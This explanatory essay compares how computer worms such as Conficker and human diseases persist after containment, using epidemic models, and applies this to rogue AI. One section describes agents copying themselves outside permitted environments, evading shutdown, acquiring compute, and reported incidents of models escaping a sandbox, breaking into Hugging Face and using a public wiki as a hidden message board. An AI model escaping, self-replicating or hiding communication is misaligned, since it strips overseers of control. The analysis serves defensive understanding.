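# Endemic persistence after containment: computer worms, human diseases and rogue AI

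## What does it mean for an outbreak to be contained but not eradicated?

Conficker is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one Windows machine to the next without anyone's help. In 2009 defenders cut it off from its operators, who eventually abandoned it. About six years after the cut-off, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, still counted nearly a million infected machines.

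The defenders had won by most measures, but the worm was still there. Similarly, health services keep most human diseases under control, sometimes at very low levels, but almost never get rid of them. Researchers now ask whether AI systems that copy themselves onto other people's machines could persist in the same way. Answering that question requires some terms from computer security and public health.

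A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself that can in turn copy themselves. The measles virus and the computer worm Conficker are replicators, but a photocopied page is not, because it cannot copy itself. A replicator's host is whatever it occupies, such as a child with measles, a fox with rabies or an office PC with a worm.

Criminals often use worms to build a botnet, a set of infected machines that one operator can command, for instance to send spam. To receive commands, the machines have to contact the operator, usually at an internet address fixed in advance or calculated from the date. Defenders who gain control of those addresses can redirect them to their own server, called a sinkhole. The infected machines then contact the defenders, who can count them, and stop receiving the operator's orders. But the sinkhole doesn't remove the worm, so the machines stay infected.

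Here, containment means stopping an outbreak from growing, or preventing its worst effects, without removing every copy. A measure can do one without the other. A sinkhole prevents a worm's worst effects, although the worm may keep spreading. A quarantine stops a disease from spreading while the people inside are still ill.

Whether an outbreak grows depends on its reproduction number, the average number of hosts that each infected host infects. Epidemiologists write R0 for the value at the start, when nobody has protection, and R for the value under present conditions. If R is 2, 100 cases lead to 200, and those 200 lead to 400. If vaccination or patching (fixing the software flaw that a worm uses) lowers R to 0.8, 100 cases lead to 80, then 64, and about 11 after ten rounds. If R is exactly 1, the number of cases stays level.

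### From control to extinction

Most people in public health start from a five-level scale of how far a campaign has got. The scale comes from the Dahlem Workshop on the science of eradication, held in March 1997. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* sets out the levels, which differ in what has fallen to zero and over how wide an area. Together, these differences determine what defenders can stop doing.

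| Rung | What the campaign has achieved | What defenders can stop doing | Dowdle's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Illness or death down to a locally acceptable level | Nothing | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | No cases of the illness in one region | Treating the illness there; prevention continues | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infections | No infections with the agent in one region | Fighting local spread; the guard against its return continues | Measles, poliomyelitis |
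| Eradication | No infections anywhere, permanently | All measures against infection | Smallpox |
| Extinction | No copies left in nature or in laboratories | Guarding laboratory stocks as well | None |

Eradication is the largest step because only then, in Dowdle's account, can control programmes stop. Until then, a region that ends its programmes can lose what it gained. Even reaching zero cases may not be enough. The tetanus bacterium, for example, lives in soil, so a country with no cases in newborns still has to vaccinate mothers and keep births clean. Smallpox is the only human disease to have been eradicated, in 1977 according to *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*, a systematic review of such targets.

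Specialists have disagreed for decades about the word "elimination". *How absolute is zero?*, a history of how malaria specialists have defined it, traces the first official separation of elimination from eradication to a 1982 conference report, which described elimination as geographically limited and "reversible by importation of infection from other areas". Some specialists thought the word promised too much. A year after the Dahlem definitions were endorsed, a group whose proposal appears on the website of the US public-health agency CDC wanted to replace "elimination" with "regional eradication", and to let control measures end in a region once there was no longer a risk of importation.

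The World Health Organization also uses a looser category, "elimination as a public health problem", which requires only that a disease fall below a target. The category is as old as the Dahlem definitions. Dowdle reports that the organization was already listing leprosy and Chagas disease as candidates for it in early 1997. For cervical cancer, the target is fewer than 4 cases per 100,000 women in every country. *From cervical cancer elimination to eradication of vaccine-type human papillomavirus* notes that the virus that causes the cancer can still be circulating when every country has met this target. The Carter Center, an American charity that runs disease campaigns, describes such thresholds as "arbitrarily defined". So when a country announces that it has eliminated a disease, it may mean that the infection is gone or only that the disease has fallen below a target. From here on, elimination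 means only the strict version, in which transmission has stopped within one region but the region must still guard against reintroduction.

The ladder applies fairly well to software. A company that has removed a worm from its whole network has eliminated it there, but has to keep its patches and filters in place because the internet outside is still infected. A worm is eradicated when no working machine anywhere outside a laboratory carries it. Extinction is hardly a sensible goal for software, since security firms keep samples of malicious programs on purpose and a sample takes up almost no space. Conficker was on the control rung in 2015. Its operators were gone, but some machines were still infected.

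### Three ways to remain

"Contained but not eradicated" tells us that copies are left. It doesn't tell us why, and there are at least three quite different reasons.

One way an outbreak can persist is through ongoing spread that balances removal. Hosts recover, die or get cleaned, and the replicator infects new ones at about the same rate, so the total hovers around some level while the individual hosts keep changing. Each infected host infects one other on average. Chickenpox persists this way in countries without vaccination, because each year's births supply children who have not had it yet. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an analysis of AI agents that could keep themselves running, says persistence becomes practical for software once new copies start up faster than anyone takes old ones down. Strictly, that is a condition for growth. A population that meets it expands until it runs short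 of machines or money, or until defenders speed up, and it levels off when the two rates are equal.

Another reason is remnant infections. In these cases the replicator has more or less stopped spreading, and the remaining infections date from the old outbreak. Their number only falls, but it can fall very slowly. Suppose a million machines carry a worm that no longer infects anything, and each year a fifth of those remaining get cleaned or scrapped. After five years about 330,000 are left, and after ten years still more than 100,000. Similarly, people who caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions before screening began in the early 1990s could carry the virus for decades after transfusions had stopped spreading it.

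An outbreak can also persist through reintroduction. The replicator cannot sustain itself where defenders are looking, but new copies keep arriving. They may come from a reservoir, a place where copies survive out of reach of control measures, or from an operator who releases the replicator again. Human rabies persists almost entirely this way. People practically never pass it to each other, but dogs, bats and other animals keep spreading it among themselves and to people.

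Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, works out the mathematics of this last situation for AI agents. An organisation allows a coding agent to copy itself to work on large tasks in parallel, and a small fraction of the copies start making further copies outside the permitted environment. Monitoring removes the escapees fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average. Every escaped lineage therefore dies out eventually, but new escapes can sustain the escaped population. Suppose, for illustration, that each escapee leaves 0.8 successors on average and 20 more copies escape each generation. The escaped population settles at 100, because 100 escapees leave 80 successors and the new escapes add the other 20. If the permitted population keeps growing and the same fraction of it escapes each generation, the expected number of escapees grows without limit.

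A replicator is endemic in the strict sense if it is continually present in a population without having to be brought in from outside. Only ongoing spread meets this definition, though people use "endemic" loosely for all three. Whether a replicator is endemic in the strict sense also depends on how the population is defined. For example, rabies is endemic among the animals of many countries but not among the people who live beside them.

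### Why the difference matters

A single campaign that cleans half the infected hosts has different effects on the three kinds of outbreak. If each outbreak starts with 100 infected hosts, the remnant outbreak drops to 50 and keeps shrinking, so the campaign does lasting good. The outbreak with ongoing spread climbs back towards its old level, because the campaign hasn't changed how fast the replicator spreads or how fast hosts lose it. The outbreak sustained by reintroduction climbs back too. In the example with 20 arrivals per generation, it goes from 50 to 60, then 68, and so on towards 100.

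To end ongoing spread, defenders have to protect enough hosts, or remove infections quickly enough, to push R below 1 and keep it there until the last case is gone. The classic way to do this is to patch or vaccinate healthy hosts. That does little against remnants, because the healthy hosts were already in little danger. To eliminate remnants, defenders can either find and clean the infected hosts or wait for the infections to die out.

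Better removal shrinks a population that is replenished by new arrivals, but can't eliminate it. If defenders in the example halve the successors per escapee from 0.8 to 0.4, the population settles at about 33 instead of 100. It reaches zero only if the arrivals stop. Cadotte shows that even a dwindling supply of arrivals can be too much if the goal is to limit the cumulative population. If arrivals fall over the generations to a half, a third, a quarter of their first level and so on, the escaped population tends to zero, but its sum over all generations has no upper bound. Defenders therefore need to stop arrivals at their source, whether that is an animal population, a criminal group or an AI deployment that allows escapes. Dowdle is relatively hopeful about doing this for diseases, arguing that an independent reservoir makes eradication harder but doesn't rule it out, provided that the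 available tools can reach the reservoir.

Defenders often cannot tell from a count alone which situation they are in. A level count is equally consistent with ongoing spread and steady reintroduction. A slow decline could come from remnants or from a replicator that is still spreading with R a little below 1. Real outbreaks can also be mixtures. To separate the explanations, someone has to find out which infections are new and where they came from, which is much more work than counting.

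Testing each strain by itself can also mislead. Cadotte constructs two lineages of agents that each shrink by a quarter per generation when alone but help each other to reproduce, for example because one supplies stolen passwords and the other computing power. Starting from one unit of each, the pair grows to about 128 units in fifteen generations. Alone, either lineage would have shrunk to roughly a hundredth of a unit by then, and an investigator who studied it in isolation could reasonably have taken it for a remnant.

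### Rogue AI populations

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer, see the result and act again. Here, a rogue AI population means agents that run and copy themselves without the permission or control of any person responsible for them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how one could arise. One or a few agents acquire the ability to copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. The result is a "self-sustaining population" that outlives its original task and runs without authorisation from any principal (the person or organisation that an agent acts for).

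"Self-sustaining" suggests ongoing spread, but Reid and colleagues also include copies that keep running unsupervised after an organisation believes it has shut them down. These could instead be remnants, which use resources and take actions but never produce another copy. The distinction matters for AI because only a remnant population has an end date of sorts. In either case, there may be no single way to shut down all the copies. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a laboratory demonstration, that containing an agent that spreads by itself means disabling every copy.

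As of early December 2026 there is no public report of a rogue AI population that has established itself, but some incidents look like steps towards one. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that in July 2026 models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a separate case, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used a public wiki as a shared message board. Researchers have also built a prototype AI worm that learns as it spreads, which *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes as a way to prepare for the real thing. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts such events into types, using the Hugging Face attack as a running example.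 By its account, AIs have already broken into other systems and out of containment, while full escape "remain[s] hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

Some experts object to the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents had done what their training rewarded and that the sandboxes were extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the Hugging Face break-in negligence. They may well be right about these cases, but whether an agent has its own agenda makes little difference to whether it persists. Conficker had no agenda, and it persisted after its operators lost interest in it.

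The lack of reports is decent evidence that no large population exists, and weaker evidence that no small ones do. Defenders could count Conficker's hosts because infected machines kept contacting addresses that the defenders had taken over. An AI agent need not contact any such address. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described to the Associated Press an agent running on outside hardware that it pays for, or that somebody else pays for without knowing the agent is there. Defenders have no comparable way to count agents of this kind.

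## When does a replicator settle at a steady level instead of dying out?

Defenders who can count infected hosts still need a model to work out whether the infection will last. The simplest one that allows a steady level is the SIS (susceptible, infected, susceptible) model, in which a host that loses the infection can catch it again at once, like a PC that is cleaned but not patched. Brightwell, House and Luczak (2013), in *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic*, consider the model too simple for most real epidemics, though it can suit sexually transmitted and hospital-acquired infections. It is still the easiest model for seeing what keeps an infection at a steady level.

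### Spread against removal

Suppose there are N hosts, of which I are infected. Each infected host makes b contacts per month that would pass the infection to a susceptible host. Only a share 1 - I/N of those contacts reach a susceptible host, and the rest land on hosts that already have the infection. Meanwhile each infected host recovers at rate g, so that an infection lasts 1/g months on average. The number of infected hosts then changes at the speed

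dI/dt = bI(1 - I/N) - gI

where the first term is new infections per month and the second is recoveries. One infected host makes b contacts a month for 1/g months, so R0 = b/g.

When infections are rare, nearly every contact counts, and the infection grows if b is larger than g. As it grows it wastes more of its contacts. Growth stops when the two terms are equal, which happens at

I = N(1 - 1/R0)

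With 9,000 machines, b = 1.5 and g = 1, R0 is 1.5 and the steady level is a third of the machines, or 3,000. At that level, infected machines make 4,500 contacts a month. Two thirds of these reach clean machines, causing 3,000 new infections, which equals the number owners remove. If a clean-up cuts the number of infected machines to 1,500, there are 1,875 new infections a month against 1,500 removals, so the number climbs again. If the number starts above the steady level, at 6,000 for example, it falls.

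Cutting R0 by 30%, from 1.5 to 1.05, lowers the steady level by about 86%, to about 5% of hosts. Cutting R0 by another 5% removes the remaining infections. A low steady level can therefore mean that defenders are close to eliminating the infection, but not that it is about to go away by itself.

The same arithmetic applies to immunity. If a share v of hosts is immune, then R = (1 - v)R0, which falls to 1 when v = 1 - 1/R0. *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (Britton and Pardoux, 2018) derives this threshold for vaccination. For R0 = 1.5, the threshold is a third of hosts, the same share that the SIS infection would occupy if no hosts were immune. The two shares are equal because contact with an immune host, like contact with an already infected one, causes no new infection.

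### Infections that leave immunity behind

Measles gives lifelong immunity, and a patched PC is immune to a worm that relies on the flaw the patch fixes. The SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered) describes such cases. In a closed population, an SIR infection always burns out because it uses up its susceptible hosts. It can last only if new ones keep arriving, such as newborn babies or newly installed machines without the patch.

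Let x be the share of the population that is susceptible, y the share that is infected, and m the rate at which individuals die and newborns replace them. Then

dx/dt = m - bxy - mx

dy/dt = bxy - gy - my

Births add to the susceptible share, while infection and death reduce it. Infection adds to the infected share, while recovery and death reduce it. R0 is now b/(g + m), because death can also end an infection. Setting both rates of change to zero gives a steady state with x = 1/R0 and y = e(1 - 1/R0). Here e = m/(g + m), which is roughly the fraction of a lifetime that one infection lasts.

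That fraction is tiny for a short illness. Britton and Pardoux use the example of measles before vaccination, with R0 about 15, a week of infectiousness and a life of 75 years. A week is about one part in 3,900 of that life, so at the steady state only about 240 people in a million have measles at any moment. An SIS infection, which leaves no immunity, would infect 93% of its hosts at the same R0. Immunity makes an infection much rarer, which matters a great deal when chance fluctuations can wipe it out.

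### What chance adds

The equations above allow fractional numbers of infected machines, but real infections come in whole numbers. Once the number reaches zero, the infection is gone unless somebody reintroduces it.

Chance matters most at the very start. Suppose one infected host arrives in a large susceptible population, and let q be the probability that its whole line dies out. Either the host recovers before infecting anyone, with probability g/(b + g), or it infects someone first, with probability b/(b + g). In the second case there are two infected hosts and both lines have to die out, with probability q². So

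q = g/(b + g) + q²b/(b + g)

The solutions are q = 1 and q = g/b = 1/R0. When R0 is above 1, the smaller solution is the correct one. At R0 = 1.5, two in three introductions die out. The probability that three separate introductions all die out is 8/27, or about 30%, and for ten it is below 2%. A replicator that can spread may therefore need several introductions before it becomes established, so a few failed escapes are weak evidence that it can't spread.

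The exact probability of dying out depends on how much infections vary in length. The result 1/R0 holds when hosts recover at a constant rate, which makes many infections very short. If every infection lasts equally long, Britton and Pardoux's equations give a die-out probability of about 42% at R0 = 1.5, rather than 67%.

An infection that survives its start usually settles near the steady level, but it can't stay there forever. Sooner or later a run of recoveries with too few new infections takes it to zero. For the SIS model, Luczak, in *Extinction time for the weaker of two competing stochastic SIS logistic epidemics*, gives the average wait, crediting Barbour (1976) and Andersson and Djehiche (1998). In units of the average recovery time 1/g, and for large N, it is

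T ≈ √(2π/N) × R0/(R0 - 1)² × e^(vN), with v = ln R0 - 1 + 1/R0

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and v is a small positive number that depends only on R0. Because N is in the exponent, the time to extinction grows roughly exponentially with the number of hosts. At R0 = 1.5, v is about 0.072, and the formula gives about 2,040 recovery times for 100 hosts. Doering, Sargsyan and Sander also derive an exact sum in *Extinction times for birth-death processes*. It gives about 2,400, so the approximation is decent even for so few hosts. With 200 hosts the time to extinction is about two million recovery times, and with 1,000 hosts it is about 10^31. If an infection lasts a week, 10^31 recovery times is more than ten billion billion times the age of the universe.

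*Approximating time to extinction for endemic infection models* (2017) explains that an established infection has the same chance of dying out each week, whether it has stayed near its steady level for one year or ten.

Infections die out on a very different timescale below the threshold. The table shows the average time until the last infection is gone if a million hosts all start out infected and each infection lasts a month on average. The figures for R0 below 1 come from Brightwell and colleagues' formula, those for R0 = 1 from Doering and colleagues', and the last from the formula above.

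| R0 | Average time to the last removal |
|---|---|
| 0 (no spread) | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 26 months |
| 0.95 | 14 years |
| 1 | about 165 years |
| 1.05 | more than 10^500 years |

Small differences in R0 matter most between 0.95 and 1.05. At 0.95 the defenders can wait for the replicator to die out, though this takes rather a long time, while at 1.05 waiting won't eliminate it. Someone who watched the number of infections for a year or two might not be able to tell the two cases apart.

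When R0 is just below the threshold, the last stage of decline is also erratic. Brightwell and colleagues show that once infections fall to about 1/(1 - R0), which is 20 when R0 is 0.95, their number fluctuates instead of falling smoothly. They found departures from a smooth decline in the final phases of Ebola in Sierra Leone, smallpox and polio, though they consider this support tentative. Still, it suggests that a small rise late in a campaign needn't mean that the campaign has failed.

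These results assume that b and g stay constant. If conditions switch at random between good and bad periods, the average time to extinction may grow only as a power of the number of hosts, not exponentially, according to *Large population asymptotics for a multitype stochastic SIS epidemic model* (2021). The astronomical numbers are therefore best read as showing that chance alone will not end the spread, though seasons, new defences or a change of software might.

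### How many hosts an infection needs

Chance is a much bigger threat to the persistence of an infection that leaves immunity. In a population of a million, measles at its steady state would have about 240 cases, but Britton and Pardoux approximate the typical random swing as about 260, so cases could easily fall to zero. They define the critical community size as the population at which the average number of cases is three times the typical swing. The infection dies out quickly in much smaller populations and persists for a very long time in much larger ones. They acknowledge that the choice of three is arbitrary. For measles, it gives a critical size of about 8 million people, or about 10 million without their rounding.

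The average time before an infection dies out rises steeply with population size. In *On the time to extinction in recurrent epidemics*, Nåsell simulated an infection with values close to polio's. Each case lasted about five weeks, life expectancy was fifty years, and R0 was about 10. The infection persisted for an average of about 6 years in a population of 20,000, 33 years in one of 50,000, and 285 years in one of 100,000.

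In the 1950s, the statistician Maurice Bartlett compared measles reports from British and American cities and found that the disease repeatedly died out in the smaller ones. According to *Measles Endemicity in Insular Populations* (Black, 1966), he put the dividing line at 250,000 to 300,000 inhabitants. Cities are imperfect test cases, however, because travellers bring measles back so often that a local extinction may never show up in the reports.

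Black therefore studied 19 island communities, using monthly reports from 1949 to 1964. Only Hawaii, with 550,000 people, had measles in every month. Fiji, with 346,000, had it in 64% of months, Iceland in 61%, Samoa in 28% and the Cook Islands, with 16,000 people, in 6%. Guam and Bermuda had measles far more often than their size would suggest, and both had large transient military populations and frequent flights. Black thought cases brought in by travel might have hidden breaks in local transmission in Hawaii too. He concluded that measles could fade out in a closely settled community of 350,000 and possibly in one of over 500,000, while a scattered population might sustain it with fewer people because each epidemic took longer to spread.

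Conlan and Grenfell (2007), in *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles*, give the accepted range for the measles threshold as 250,000 to 500,000 people. The simple model correctly predicts that a threshold exists, but its figure of 8 million is 16 to 32 times as large. *Disease extinction and community size* reports that models of its time generally made measles too prone to extinction, and that a more realistic distribution of how long infections last brought the threshold much closer to the observed one. I expect a simple model of a worm to have similar errors, so I would trust these models to show which factors matter but not to give exact numbers.

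Fast spread can even make a disease more likely to die out. When measles reached populations that had never had it, such as the Faroe Islands in 1846 and Fiji in 1875, it infected nearly everyone within months. Conlan and Grenfell point out that the virus then has to survive until births have supplied enough new hosts. With R0 at 15, about a fifteenth of the population has to be susceptible before measles can spread again. If the epidemic infects everyone and births add 2% of the population each year, that takes more than three years, and the virus will usually have died out by then.

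A higher birth rate generally helps measles persist, but not always. In Conlan and Grenfell's simulations, the population measles needed to persist roughly doubled as yearly births rose from 15 to 30 per thousand people, because larger epidemics left deeper troughs in cases. At 40 births per thousand, epidemics came every year, the troughs were shallower, and the population needed fell sharply.

Chickenpox can persist in small populations because the virus can lie dormant in a person for years and return when there are new children to infect. Black puts its critical community size below 1,000 people. Dormancy lets an infection persist with far fewer hosts than it would need if it had to spread continuously.

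### Remnants and the last infection

Some populations last for a while without any new spread. Suppose N infections remain and each disappears independently at rate g. While n are left, the next removal comes after 1/(gn) on average. Adding up these waits from n = N down to n = 1 gives, very nearly,

T ≈ (ln N + 0.577)/g

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N and 0.577 is Euler's constant. Brightwell and colleagues' general formula reduces to this when there is no spread.

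In the previous section's example, a million machines were infected and a fifth of the remaining infections disappeared each year, which corresponds to g of about 0.22 per year. Half the infections are gone after three years and 99% after about 21. But the last one survives for about 65 years on average, so most of that time passes after 99% of the infections are gone.

By the same formula, a one-off campaign that cleans 90% of the machines ends the infection only about ten years sooner. Permanently doubling the removal rate halves the wait, to about 32 years. The formula is probably too optimistic for real machines, because it assumes they all have the same chance of removal. If a few are much less likely to be cleaned or scrapped than the rest, how long the infection lasts depends on those few.

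### Populations that depend on arrivals

Now suppose that the replicator does spread, but too slowly to replace its losses, and that new copies keep coming in from outside. Let b be the rate at which each copy produces another, d the rate at which each copy disappears for any reason (the g of the earlier models), and s the number of arrivals per week. The replicator is rare enough that it doesn't run short of hosts. Its number is steady when gains equal losses, so s + bI = dI, which gives

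I = s/(d - b)

Each arrival starts a chain that averages 1/(1 - R) infections, counting the arrival itself, where R = b/d. With R at 0.8, that is five infections, each lasting 1/d weeks on average. Multiplying arrivals per week by infections per arrival and weeks per infection gives s/(d - b) again.

The steady level is above zero whenever s is above zero, as with the escaped AI agents in the previous section, but it depends heavily on how far b is below d. With 20 arrivals a week and d = 1, the population averages 100 if b is 0.8, as in that example, but only 20 if copies never reproduce, and 2,000 if b is 0.99. Defenders who see 2,000 copies might well conclude that the replicator sustains itself, but the population would eventually die out if the arrivals stopped.

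The steady level is an average, so it can mislead when arrivals are rare. With one arrival every two years or so (s = 0.01) and b = 0.8, the formula gives an average of 0.05 copies, but there would be no copies about 98% of the time and an occasional short outbreak. Whether this counts as persistence is partly a matter of definition, but defenders still have to be ready for the next outbreak.

Arrivals also help an infection persist where it could sustain itself but keeps dying out by chance. They brought measles back to Iceland each time it disappeared. *Persistence in Epidemic Metapopulations*, a study of measles, mumps, rubella and whooping cough, found that all four persisted less well on islands. Measles and whooping cough also died out locally less often where migrants made up a larger share of the population. The effect for rubella and mumps was weaker and could have been chance.

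### When some hosts have far more contacts than others

So far every host has been equally likely to meet every other, but in the early 1990s people mostly swapped floppy disks with the same few colleagues and friends. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM began to model viruses on such networks in 1991, and in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) they compared models with incidents in a large population of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly, they argued, because many were below the epidemic threshold. Those that did spread were slower than exponential growth would predict. Local swapping could explain this, since a virus soon reaches machines that are already infected. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) likewise found viruses to be much rarer than many people had claimed.

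Some computer viruses persisted for a long time while infecting very few machines. In the SIS model, that requires R0 to be barely above 1, and it would be odd for so many viruses to have values that close to 1.

In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed 814 computer viruses that the trade journal Virus Bulletin had recorded between 1996 and 2000. Many disappeared within two months. The survivors then dwindled steadily, with a typical lifetime of about 14 months for viruses that infected boot sectors or documents and 6 to 9 months for those that infected program files. Antivirus software that could remove a new virus was usually on sale within days or weeks of the first report, but this was evidently not enough to eliminate the virus when people didn't install the software.

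Their explanation was the shape of the network. In a scale-free network, most machines have few links, but a small number have enormously many. When they simulated an SIS infection on such networks, they found no threshold. However slowly the virus spread, it persisted in a sufficiently large network, though at a very low level. If L is the rate of spread along one link divided by the rate of cure, and machines average six links each, the infected share in their model is roughly 2e^(-1/(3L)) for small L. That is about 7% of machines at L = 0.1 and about 0.25% at L = 0.05. If every machine had exactly six links, both infections would die out, because six times L would be less than one.

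Highly connected machines have this effect because they are both easy to infect and good at infecting others. In the approximation that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani use, the threshold for L is the average number of links per machine divided by the average of the squared number of links. In a network of 1,000 machines where 990 have 4 links and ten have 204, the average is still 6 but the average square is 432. The threshold is therefore 1/72, twelve times lower than the 1/6 it would be if every machine had 6 links.

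Robert May and Alun Lloyd soon replied, as the review *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* recounts, that real networks are finite. The best-connected machine has a finite number of links, so the average squared number of links is also finite and there is a threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani then calculated its value. I think the reply is right but weakens the original result less than it seems to, because the threshold in a large and very uneven network may be too low for defenders to reach by ordinary means.

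eWeek's *Under the Microscope* reported that Lloyd also objected to the use of SIS because it lets the same machine catch the virus and pass it on repeatedly. That is wrong for most human viruses, but for computers it depends on whether the owner closes the security hole after removing the virus. The missing threshold doesn't depend on using SIS, since Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani note in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* that other work had found the same for SIR epidemics. With immunity, though, an outbreak still needs a supply of new hosts to last.

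The same chapter argues that scale-free networks call for different immunisation strategies. In the example with 1,000 machines, patching ten at random raises the threshold by about 1%. Patching the ten best-connected machines raises it from 1/72 to at least 1/4, because no remaining machine has more than 4 links. To do this, defenders have to know which machines those are and have access to them. Targeted patching also helps only against a replicator that spreads along the network's links. A worm that picks internet addresses at random can reach any exposed machine directly, so the pattern of links matters much less.

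## Why did Conficker outlast the campaign against it?

On 23 October 2008, before Conficker appeared, Microsoft patched the Windows flaw that the worm would use. The flaw let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine over the network. Attack code was already circulating, so Microsoft didn't wait for its usual monthly release date. The first version of the worm, Conficker A, appeared on 21 November, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the US Department of Homeland Security and based on interviews with 15 of the defenders.

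Infected machines scanned the internet for others that lacked the patch. Within fifteen hours, the number of infected computers probing sensors run by the research institute SRI rose from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000. In January 2009 the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers were still unpatched. People with pirated copies of Windows were especially unlikely to install updates.

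Conficker B came out on 29 December and no longer depended on the flaw. It copied itself onto USB sticks and got into shared network folders by trying passwords such as "123456", so a patched machine could still catch it. It also switched off Windows' automatic updates and many antivirus programs, the usual means of removing it. The British, French and German armed forces found infections on their computers.

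### Blocking 250 names a day

Each day, every infected machine calculated the same list of 250 domain names (internet addresses such as "example.com") and tried to contact them for instructions. The operators could calculate the list too and had to register only one of the names to reach the infected machines, while defenders had to block all 250 every day.

Researchers soon worked out how the worm produced its list of domain names, so they could predict the names. But defenders who held a domain couldn't use it to send infected machines a removal program, because the worm accepted only code that carried its operators' digital signature (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*).

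At first a few researchers registered the worm's domain names at their own expense. One firm, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 a day. In early February 2009 the companies that run .com, .org and other large domains agreed to block the names themselves, and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, waived its fees. China's registry joined too. When Microsoft announced the coalition on 12 February, it already held every name the worm would generate over the next ten days. It became known as the Conficker Working Group.

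The operators responded within weeks with Conficker C, which could choose from 50,000 domain names a day across about 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .cn). Each machine tried only 500 of them, but defenders had to cover the whole list. Conficker C also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another, so they could receive new code without contacting any domain.

Machines running the older versions still had to download C from internet domains, and in March the defenders failed to register some of them. The Rendon Group's narrative describes two missed domains, on 10 and 17 March, though another passage in the same report says there were three. In all, nearly a million machines moved to C.

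C was due to start contacting its longer list on 1 April. The group had less than three weeks to bring in more than 100 national registries. Most cooperated, although some wanted a court order first. Newspapers and television predicted trouble on 1 April, but nothing happened that day. About a week later the operators used the direct connections between machines to install a spam program and fake antivirus software priced at $50 to $100. According to Asghari and colleagues, close to a million people bought the fake software. The program that installed it removed itself on 3 May, leaving C in place. When the Rendon Group wrote its report in 2010, the operators had not issued another update.

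### Why containment worked better than cleanup

All but one of the people the Rendon Group interviewed thought the Working Group had at least partly succeeded in slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. But they described the cleanup of infected machines with phrases such as "absolute failure" and "barely even touched".

The first judgement is fair for versions A and B, which made up most of the botnet. It is less fair for C, which the operators managed to use. The defenders may also have been lucky. Several of them said that a determined author would eventually have found a gap in the blocking, and the Rendon Group remarks that Conficker's author didn't seem to have tried very hard.

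The group needed help from about 110 registries to block the domain names, but to clean the machines it would have had to reach the owners of at least five million computers, most of whom had no reason to suspect anything. It had not planned to do so. In February some members thought they could "patch our way out of the problem" if they held the operators off for long enough. The group set up a cleanup team only after 1 April.

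The team had neither the authority nor the money to clean up infected computers. Some companies earned fees by cleaning particular internet providers' networks, but nobody was paying to clean the internet as a whole. Jose Nazario, who led the effort, said in Threatpost's *Conficker Working Group* that members had considered but rejected posting consumers millions of CDs that bundled a removal program with songs or game demos. Rodney Joffe, who later chaired the group, complained that laws against running programs on other people's computers without permission also stopped researchers from releasing software that would disable the worm.

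Containment probably made cleanup harder to pay for. Once the operators had lost control of a machine, Conficker no longer did much harm to its owner, and the internet provider had little reason to spend money on a support call. In December 2009 DiMino (2009), a co-founder of the botnet-tracking nonprofit Shadowserver, published infection figures for individual networks in *Conficker may be forgotten, but it's not gone*, hoping to get providers to act. Four years later Jisc (2014), which supports the UK's academic network, switched off its own Conficker monitoring because it produced only a handful of alerts a day about a low threat. That was a sensible use of staff time, but such decisions leave the last infections in place.

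The registries had to keep blocking domain names for as long as machines remained infected. They began asking when the work would end, and some national registries eventually stopped blocking the names used by Conficker C.

The worm also kept spreading. In May 2009, three months after the Working Group's launch, the security firm Symantec estimated that Conficker was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time.

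### Six years of sinkhole logs

Asghari and colleagues used the Working Group's sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how the number of infected machines changed. They reasoned that these changes would mainly reflect cleanup, because the operators were gone and the patches had long been available. They chose 62 countries, including the mostly rich members of the OECD and others with many infections. They left out India and Malaysia because the counts there were unreliable.

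The logs recorded internet addresses, and the number of addresses could differ greatly from the number of infected machines. In Germany a home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep the same one for months. Over a week, one infected German PC might appear as seven. The researchers therefore counted the different addresses seen in each hour and averaged those counts. This method misses machines that are switched off, but it is good enough for measuring how fast a country's infections rise or fall. They also removed sudden drops caused by sinkhole failures, and divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers to compare countries of different sizes.

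They then fitted a curve in two parts to each country. Up to the peak, the number of infections follows logistic growth, which slows as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines:

K/(1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

Here K is the ceiling, r the growth rate and t0 the midpoint of the rise. After the peak, infections decline exponentially:

He^(-c(t - tP))

where H is the height of the peak, tP its date and c the share lost per week. The researchers had tried the SIR model from the previous section, but for some countries different combinations of its parameters fitted equally well, so they couldn't have said what the parameters meant. The simpler curve fitted all 62 countries closely, with R² (the share of variation that a model accounts for) of at least 0.95.

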